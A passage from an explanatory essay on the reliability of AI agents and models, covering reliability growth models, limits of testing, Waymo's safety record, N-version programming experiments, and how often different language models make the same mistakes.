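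Nobody has published a fit of a software reliability growth model to language-model agents, mainly because suitable data is lacking. Pan and colleagues say that public collections of AI incidents describe failures without recording how much work the systems did, so nobody can turn the counts into rates. A usable log would record each failure along with the number of task-hours or tool calls, the version of the system and any repairs. They argue that the statistical methods are ready, but no such public log of agents in use exists yet.

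The closest precedent comes from self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them to report mileage and every disengagement, which is when a car leaves autonomous mode. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* applied eight growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. Goel–Okumoto's forecasts were too optimistic, and Musa–Okumoto's were the best calibrated. After correction for past bias, most of the models predicted a similar median distance to the next disengagement, between 7,000 and 8,000 miles.

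*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) fitted growth models to the disengagements of individual cars and found improvement at some manufacturers. Pan and colleagues later analysed monthly totals for December 2017 to November 2019:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% (may be chance) |
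| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% (may be chance) |

Waymo's apparent improvement was nearly statistically significant in a standard test that assumes disengagements are independent. But monthly disengagement counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent, and once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, the trend was indistinguishable from zero. Agent failures probably cluster too, since one faulty update or broken website can cause many failures on the same day. A growth model that ignores this clustering will give estimates that look more precise than they are.

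Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of failure. A cautious test driver may take over when the car would have driven safely, and a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over.

Other studies are related to the question but do not answer it. Pan and colleagues describe work by Faddi and others that fitted growth models to the errors of an image classifier as developers retrained it against deliberately misleading images. The classifier used no tools and carried out no long tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the Goel–Okumoto curve from a step-by-step model of an agent, but the curve gives the chance that one run has succeeded after a certain number of steps, not the effect of repairs over weeks or months. Its tests also used controlled records instead of an agent at work. Liu (2026), in *ADE-PRF*, forecast a "health" score for six agents eight hours ahead during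 15 days of operation. The score combines 20 signals, such as response times and the consistency of outputs, so forecasting it accurately does not predict how often the agents fail.

### How far away is 99% on a day's work?

Although growth models don't apply across generations, METR's trend allows a rough calculation of when agents might complete eight-hour tasks 99% of the time. The calculation, which is not a prediction, starts from the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026 and assumes that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

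If the hazard is constant, an agent needs a 50% horizon of about 552 hours to succeed at 99% of eight-hour tasks. That is about 20 times the current horizon, or 4.35 doublings, and

4.35 × 3.6 months ≈ 16 months.

Under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the agent would need a horizon of about 9,300 hours, which is more than four years of full-time human work. Reaching that horizon would take 8.4 doublings, or about 30 months.

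| Curve | 50% horizon needed for 99% | Time to 99% | Time to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 552 hours | 16 months | 28 months |
| METR's logistic, GPT-5's slope | about 2,100 hours | 23 months | 37 months |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | about 9,300 hours | 30 months | 50 months |

The projected dates for reaching 99% range from about March 2028 to May 2029. They depend as much on the pace of progress as on the shape of the curve. If the doubling time returned to METR's original estimate of seven months, 99% would be 30 months away under constant hazard and 59 months away under the Weibull.

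The calculation also assumes that each curve keeps its shape far beyond the tasks METR has tested. To check a 552-hour horizon directly, METR would need many tasks that take people hundreds of hours, so testing for 99% success on eight-hour tasks would be more practical. Agents may take longer to reach the same standard on messier real work.

Ruiqi Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, which found that an agent's 50% horizon is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter if it has to succeed in all four of four runs rather than just one. By that ratio, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to 11 or 12 hours, and at the current pace agents would need between four and five months to make up the difference.

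### What testing can prove

A company that needs to know an agent's current failure rate can test the agent on a sample of its real tasks. If the trials are independent and the agent fails each one with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

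| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1% | 300 | 7 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 days |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 1 month |
| Below 0.001% | 300,000 | 10 months |

One failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half, from 300 to about 470 for the 1% claim. The last row corresponds to 99.999% success, the upper end of what Rabanser and colleagues suggested for unsupervised, high-stakes work. That test would take ten months, during which the time horizon of the best models would double almost three times at the current pace. By then, many users would have moved to a newer model that the test did not cover.

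Developers can run many copies of an agent at once, so large numbers of short tests are much easier to run than they are for cars or aeroplanes. But the trials must be independent samples of the work the agent will do. Suppose a tester runs an agent 30 times on each of 100 tasks, and all 3,000 runs succeed. The tester can be confident that the agent rarely fails on those 100 tasks, but it could still fail every time on up to 3% of tasks in the operational profile, because the sample contained only 100 different tasks. Testing new tasks would reduce this uncertainty more than repeating the same ones.

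For some systems, no feasible test is long enough to show that they are reliable enough. Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, described this problem in two papers in 1993. If software must fail no more than once in a billion hours, a traditional target for the most dangerous failures in civil aircraft, 95% confidence requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of running a single copy. Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with prior beliefs, do not remove the difficulty. If a tester initially considers every failure rate equally likely, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000.

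Strong evidence from outside the test can reduce the amount of testing needed. The RAND Corporation calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* found that 69 million miles would be enough for an assessor who was already 90% sure that the car met a much stricter safety target. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest that such confidence could come from a simple safety system, separate from the machine-learning software, with a design that engineers can check by conventional means. For an agent, a similar safeguard could be a database permission that makes deletion impossible, which can justify more confidence about that one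 kind of failure than a very long run of successful tests.

Any change to the system weakens this evidence. A growth model may fail to predict a sudden rise in failures after the latest update, even if it forecast every previous version well, because it has no data from the new version until something goes wrong. Zhao, Salako and colleagues therefore consider growth models useful for planning road tests but unsuitable as the basis for a safety decision. They show how an assessor can carry some evidence over to a new version or environment, but only if there are grounds for believing the change has not made the system less safe.

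A change in the mix of tasks can also weaken the evidence. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate what a tester can still claim when the mix of demands in use differs from the mix in the test. For example, if 1% of test cases but 10% of real requests involve payments, 3,000 successful tests include only 30 payments. The upper bound on the failure rate for payments alone is 10%, so the upper bound for all requests is at least 1%, ten times the 0.1% that the test seemed to establish.

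### Waymo's record

Waymo has now driven enough miles to measure some failure rates directly. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough for that many miles to give a meaningful rate.

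Deaths are much rarer. RAND's calculation uses a human rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in the 270 million miles Waymo has driven. RAND found that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show that self-driving cars were no worse than people, so Waymo's record would fall just short even if nobody had died in a crash. It could not show that Waymo's cars prevented 82% of deaths. Waymo also changed its software during those miles, so the average may not describe the current version.

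In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

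These events are compatible with a low crash rate. Freeway construction closures are a tiny part of all driving, so cars can handle them badly without much effect on a crash rate averaged over hundreds of millions of miles. A large fleet also meets rare conditions often. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so a fault that occurs once in a million rides will occur about every two weeks. When cars with the same software reach the same closure, the second car is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

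## Do independently written programs fail independently?

Running two copies of a program doesn't protect against a mistake in the code because, as Avižienis pointed out, copying software also copies its dormant faults. He and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming in 1978 to get around this. In this method, N teams write the same program from one specification without talking to one another. The versions run side by side on every input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

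The hope is that separate teams will make different mistakes, so that their programs fail on different inputs. If each of three versions fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is

3p² − 2p³.

Three versions that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would then produce a failed vote only about three times in a million.

By the mid-1980s, engineers were already using pairs of programs in safety-critical equipment. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected if the programs disagreed, and Swedish State Railways turned signals red when its two programs gave different results. Both systems could switch to a safe state, so they only had to detect a disagreement. A system that must keep giving correct answers needs a majority of its programs to be right. Some advocates expected voting to work so well that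 each version could be less reliable than a program used alone would have to be, and one suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test whether independently written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for an imaginary anti-missile system. Each program took up to 100 radar points and checked 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size. It then combined the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

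Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, since a single set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from the reference program's.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average was 702 failures in a million inputs, or 0.07%. Even the worst was right 99% of the time. But they failed together far too often:

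| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the million inputs. If failures were independent, the expected number would be about 127, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software blog Shape of Code. The gap is wider for larger groups. Three or more versions failed on 704 inputs, but given the individual versions' failure rates, the expected number under independence is less than one.

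To test independence formally, Knight and Leveson calculated the chance P that two or more versions fail on a given input if each fails independently at its own observed rate. If K is the number of such inputs among n, then

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

measures how many standard deviations the result lies from the prediction. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. The value was 100.51.

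Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had found by then involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching at one university doesn't explain the result. For example, one Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together on 325 inputs, where chance would produce about two.

### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The faults unique to one program included ordinary slips. One programmer typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, which caused 1,297 failures.

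The shared faults were usually more obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed whenever the second did.

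Knight and Leveson thought the programs shared mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. They also suggested that compilers and tests catch random slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the mistakes left in a finished program are more likely to be shared. They did not blame the specification, which other researchers had already used and which Knight and Leveson had corrected before the experiment.

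They cautioned that the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long and solved a single problem. They concluded that anyone who calculated the benefits of N-version programming by multiplying failure probabilities might greatly overestimate them, not that the technique was useless.

### The dispute

Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than N-version programming as a disciplined method. They thought stricter development would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

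Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They mainly answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults and never tested whether failures were independent. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, and several of theirs had done so. They also noted that their programs failed much less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates.

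Knight and Leveson argued that the UCLA specification had limited the differences between versions. It was 64 pages long, while theirs was six, and it told programmers which algorithms to use. Joseph had objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing versions give similar wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it gives no answer when it needs one.

The reply is convincing on the question of independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a larger experiment that NASA had since organised, with 20 programs from four universities. Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team. According to Knight and Leveson, the experiment's results were also inconsistent with independent failures.

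It is less clear whether stricter development would remove most shared faults, because nobody had compared the two ways of working on the same problem. One reason for doubt is that later testing of the UCLA programs uncovered five more faults, two of which were identical. This is a tiny sample, but it fits the idea that shared faults are more likely than others to survive testing. Knight and Leveson suggested that they might survive because the people who design tests tend to overlook the same things as the people who write the programs.

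### Why separate teams are not enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown mathematically why keeping teams apart does not make failures independent. The paper considers all the programs that programmers might write to a specification. The share of them that fail on input x, written θ(x), measures how hard that input is.

Writing two versions separately is then like drawing two programs at random from this population. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². In use, nobody knows which input will come next, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

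P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E stands for the average, and Var for the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. The second step follows from the definition of variance. E[θ] is the failure rate of an average version, so if two versions failed independently, the probability of both failing would be E[θ]². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Since that almost never happens, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers have nothing in common.

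Suppose θ is 0.1 on a tenth of inputs, the hard ones, and 0 on the rest. A single version fails 1% of the time. Two versions both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, or 0.1% of all inputs. That is ten times the 0.01% that independence predicts. If one version has just failed, the input must be a hard one, so a second version has a 10% chance of failing on it instead of 1%.

For a vote among three, the formula 3θ² − 2θ³ applies to each input. On the hard inputs it gives 2.8%, or 0.28% overall. Larger votes follow the same pattern:

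| Versions voting | Actual failure rate | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.28% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.001% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 0.00003% |

It takes seven versions to reach the failure rate that independence promises from three.

A developer can't work out how much voting will help from the average failure rate alone. Take an average of 1%. If every version had a 1% chance of failing on every input, failures would be independent. If instead all versions failed on the same 1% of inputs, a vote among any number of them would still fail 1% of the time. A vote can also be worse than a single program on some inputs. Where 60% of versions fail, a vote of three fails 65% of the time, and adding more versions pushes the rate towards 100%.

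Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, so they tried plausible values. In one example, an average version failed on about two in 10,000 inputs. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, but five would have been enough if the versions had failed independently.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might write. A particular pair may do much better, for instance if its two programs fail on different inputs. In the 1986 data, when one version failed on an input, another version chosen at random failed on it about 1.8% of the time, compared with its usual 0.07%. So failures were strongly related, but most still happened alone.

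### Making the versions different on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that work in deliberately different ways, such as with different programming languages or testing methods. Inputs that are hard for teams using method A may be easy for teams using method B. Each method therefore has its own θ, and the chance that a version from each fails on the same input is

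P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose methods A and B each have the 10% failure rate from the earlier example on a tenth of inputs and never fail on the rest. If it is the same tenth for both, the two versions fail together on 0.1% of inputs. If the two tenths are unrelated, they overlap on 1% of inputs, and the joint failure rate is 0.01%, as independence predicts. If they don't overlap, the two versions never fail together.

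When only one version has to work, mixing methods is a safe choice as long as they are equally good. For two-out-of-three votes, Littlewood and Miller found no such simple rule. Mixing methods can make a vote less reliable, as an invented example shows. Three rare kinds of input each make up 0.5% of the total. Versions written by method A always fail on the first and second kinds, those by method B on the second and third, and those by method C on the first and third. Each version fails 1% of the time. But in a vote with one version from each method, all three kinds of input make two versions fail, so the vote fails 1.5% of the time.

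In practice, developers rarely know which inputs a method makes hard, so they can't rely on negative covariance. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the covariance was positive when Littlewood and Miller estimated it from Knight and Leveson's data. It was negative in another experiment, in which researchers planted errors in programs, but the paper calls that case rather contrived.

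### Voting still helped

Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that their programs failed independently, but the programs still failed much less often when they voted in groups of three. About four-fifths of individual failures occurred on inputs that no other version got wrong, and a vote corrects those. Averaged over all 2,925 possible trios, a majority failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single version. If failures had been independent, the trios would have failed on about one input in a million. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19, whereas with independent failures it would have cut it by a factor of more than 600.

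NASA's 20 programs gave a similar result. The average failure rate was 0.6% for single programs and 0.02% for trios. But an average is a poor guide to any particular trio. Littlewood and colleagues note that some of Knight and Leveson's trios were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

Three versions also cost more than one, and a developer could instead spend the extra money improving a single program. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several versions are more reliable than one good one, and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failures are expensive. Littlewood and colleagues, however, thought too little data had been published to show whether the same effort would have achieved more in other ways, though they noted that improving a single program gets harder as its faults become rarer.

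Aircraft makers also disagreed. Airbus used different versions of flight-control software in its A320. Boeing decided against doing so for the 777, because keeping software teams apart would have restricted their contact with the system engineers, who help them catch errors in the requirements. This objection is serious because every version is likely to inherit a mistake in a shared specification.

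Much larger collections of programs later became available. van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 36,123 programs written to one specification, using the models of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller. van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, drew on more than 2.5 million entries to an online programming contest, covering over 1,500 problems. With so many programs for one problem, researchers can estimate θ for each input by counting how many programs fail on it, whereas 27 versions give only a crude estimate. However, contest entries are a less reliable guide to how professional teams would do on large systems.

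Anyone who cannot assume independence has to test the combined system. If two versions each failed less than once in 1,000 inputs, and failed independently, they would fail together less than once in a million. Demonstrating that directly takes about three million failure-free tests, instead of 3,000 for each version. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability the most critical systems need, so their developers cannot avoid these tests by proving independence first.

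### When coding agents write the versions

The students in 1986 logged about 48 hours each on their programs. With coding agents, producing extra versions takes much less work. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of students, using the original specification. Each of 23 language models ran in one of five harnesses and was asked to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results may not hold for the latest ones.

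| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs, one version | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per million inputs, vote of three | about 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed about half as often as the students', but trios of them failed more than three times as often as trios of the students' programs. The comparison is rough because the two teams generated their random inputs separately, and Ron and colleagues dropped any program that failed its first tests without letting the agent fix it. Shape of Code adds that later experiments with people also found lower error rates than in 1986, so the students may have been unusually error-prone.

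Most of the joint failures came from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them and is far larger when the points lie almost in a line. Programs in all three languages, by agents from different companies, made this mistake. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

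The published counts are almost exactly what we would expect if 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. On those inputs θ would be about 0.38, so voting would help little. A majority vote of three versions would still fail on about 32% of them, and a vote of seven on about 24%.

Ron and colleagues regard the fall from 387 failures to 131 as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. But a single program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for more than half of the failures, and most of the improvement came from outvoting it. Voting protects well against one unusually bad version, but here it was much less effective against the mistake that many versions shared.

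Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. The circle conditions seem hard rather than ambiguous, since the specification is clear enough about what the program must check. Another condition, on the size of an angle, was ambiguous. Programmers could reasonably evaluate it in two ways, and rounding made the results differ in borderline cases. Developers can use inputs on which several versions fail to find passages in a specification that need rewriting.

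Choosing a better agent would have helped more than voting. All 11 of the programs from OpenAI's Codex harness that passed the first 200 tests also completed the million inputs without a failure, so any one of them did better than the average voting trio. A developer could not have known from those 200 tests that the Codex programs were better, because all 48 programs had passed them.

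## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong answers far more often than they would by chance. It is less clear how much of this overlap comes from similarities between the models and how much from questions that would mislead almost any model. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests rather than from agents carrying out tasks.

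### How to measure shared error

How often two models give the same answer mostly reflects how accurate they are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated errors will both be right on 81% of questions. Researchers therefore use measures that remove the effect of both models being right.

Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly. They are both wrong on five questions, and on three of those they choose the same wrong option.

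**Agreement when both are wrong** is 3/5, or 60%. If the models chose at random among the three wrong options, it would be 33%. This measure doesn't reflect how often the models fail together. It would also be 60% if they shared all ten of their failures and gave the same wrong answer on six.

**Error consistency**, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 for image classifiers, measures whether two models fail on the same questions. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, and c is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong, then

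expected c = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (c − expected c) / (1 − expected c).

A value of 0 means the models overlap as much as chance predicts, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. In the example, c is 0.90, its expected value is 0.82, and the error consistency is 0.44. It would still be 0.44 even if the two models never chose the same wrong option.

**CAPA** (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed it to use the probability that each model gives to every option, as well as its final choice. Here c is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities:

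c = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

expected c = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1).

The sum runs over the options, and q is the average probability that a model gives to the right answer. CAPA then uses the same final formula as error consistency. If both models in the example always give their chosen option a probability of 1, CAPA is 0.36. It would fall to 0.20 if they chose different wrong options on all five shared failures.

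The chance baselines in error consistency and CAPA treat every question as equally hard. CAPA and the 33% baseline also treat every wrong option as equally likely to be chosen. Neither assumption holds on real tests, so it is hard to tell whether models are becoming more alike.

### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

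| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Agreement expected from random choices | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers scored 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and treated the difference between a model's score and their own as the model's error. These errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. This figure is probably too high, because any odd judgement by the researchers would appear as an error in every model.

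Kim and colleagues estimated that, on Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised models' agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. But two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures still gave the same answer about 40% of the time when both were wrong, so these factors explain only a small part of the gap between 42% and 13%.

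On HELM, two models' agreement on errors was only 2.2 points higher if they shared a developer. Accuracy mattered much more, with agreement about 14 points higher on HELM and 5 points higher on Hugging Face if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Newer models also make modestly more similar mistakes when they come from the same developer. Chen (2026) measured error correlations among 15 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* On a mix of fairly easy tests, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different ones. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam-style questions, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

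Models with different names can also be closely related. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They know of no publicly stated link between the two. A customer who bought one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing on those questions.

The researchers also simulated a job market to see what effects such overlap could have. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if employers had picked interviewees at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so their rejections weren't necessarily all mistakes. In a related simulation, employers who used each company's latest model hired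 better-suited people than those who used a random mix of models. The latest models' decisions were more alike, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

### When one model judges another

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues tested this by using the answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key. The resulting scores were too high for models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and too low for stronger models.

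The judge overrates the models because they share some of its errors. In this invented example, the judge answers 80% of questions correctly, and when it and a model both get a question wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

| Share of all questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Both the model and the judge are right | 58% | 78% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 11% | 5% |
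| Accuracy according to the judge | 69% | 83% |

The judge marks the weaker model's mistakes as correct whenever it makes the same mistakes, and marks the stronger model's correct answers as wrong whenever it can't answer correctly itself. As a result, a true gap of 30 points between the two models is measured as 14.

In a more realistic test by Goel and colleagues, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key, on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, as measured by CAPA, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since a capable judge tends to resemble other capable models, which deserve high scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

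For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B correct 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version, their true scores were 41% and 51%. Excluding models from the judge's own family would not remove the bias, because judges also favoured similar models from other companies. A developer can measure the bias by having people check a sample of each model's answers.

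Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. The stronger models improved more on tasks where their errors had been less similar to the weaker models' errors before training.

### Does the correlation rise with capability?

Both teams concluded that it does. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then measured each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on two benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, and in every subject of MMLU-Pro. Error consistency showed the same trend, but a measure that only compares the models' probabilities, without correcting for chance, stayed flat.

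A measured rise doesn't have to mean that models are becoming more alike. Better models fail on fewer and harder questions, and Eckhardt and Lee's argument about varying difficulty applies to models as well as programs. Write θ for the chance that a model of a given strength fails a particular question, and m for the average of θ. If models fail independently on each question, their error consistency is

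Var(θ) / (m(1 − m)).

Suppose weak models fail 60% of the harder half of a test and 40% of the easier half, while strong models fail 20% of the harder half and none of the easier half. The variance in failure rate across the test is 0.01 in both cases, but error consistency rises from 0.04 to 0.11, even though the strong models have nothing in common except the test.

Tempting wrong answers can have a similar effect. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions, and ten of them contain a trap that leads every model to the same wrong option. Two weak models also have to guess on 40 others. On average, both guess wrong on 22.5 of those and pick the same wrong option on 7.5, so they agree on 17.5 of their 32.5 joint failures, or 54%. Two stronger models know the answers to the 40 and fail only on the traps, so they agree on 100% of their joint failures, even though they share only 10 wrong answers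 rather than 17.5. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which suggests that such traps exist.

Wrong answer keys also make the mistakes of more capable models look more alike. If 3% of the keys are wrong, two perfect models will appear to fail on the same 3% of questions and to give the same wrong answer each time. Wrong keys hardly affect the results of models that get half the test wrong.

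Kim and colleagues controlled for none of these three effects, and they acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in difficulty and in how attractive the wrong answers are. Goel and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by grouping questions by how many models got them right. Similarity was about the same at each level and slightly higher for the hardest questions, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain all of the similarity. But they averaged over models of every strength, so their test can't show whether similarity still rises with capability among equally hard questions. Neither paper describes an audit of the answer keys or a correction for tempting answers.

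Later studies fill some of these gaps. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for wrong answers that tempt many models. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they estimated chance agreement partly from how often the other 36 chose the same wrong answer as one another. Agreement still averaged about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. However, their baseline assumes that the two models fail on questions independently of each other, so differences in question difficulty could explain some of the excess.

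An audit flagged 5.5% of the estimation questions in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) as possibly having a wrong answer key. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so wrong keys were not the main cause of shared error there. Wrong keys would matter more for leading models, which make fewer mistakes of their own.

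However, some results suggest that more capable models make less similar mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but stronger models had more distinctive failures. On a scale where 0 means independence, the least similar pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80, while two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, scored 2.40. Part of this gap may come from differences in how many tests the programs failed, because two programs with very different numbers of failures cannot fail exactly the same tests.

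*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) likewise found Claude Opus 4.7 the most distinctive of 12 models on common-sense questions. But it measured distinctiveness by the raw rate at which two models both fail. That rate falls whenever either model improves, so the result is weak evidence that the mistakes themselves differ.

On multiple-choice tests, the errors of accurate models overlap more, relative to chance, than those of weak models. The evidence doesn't show that the models' underlying weaknesses are converging. The number of shared failures can also fall while the correlation rises, as in the example with the traps.

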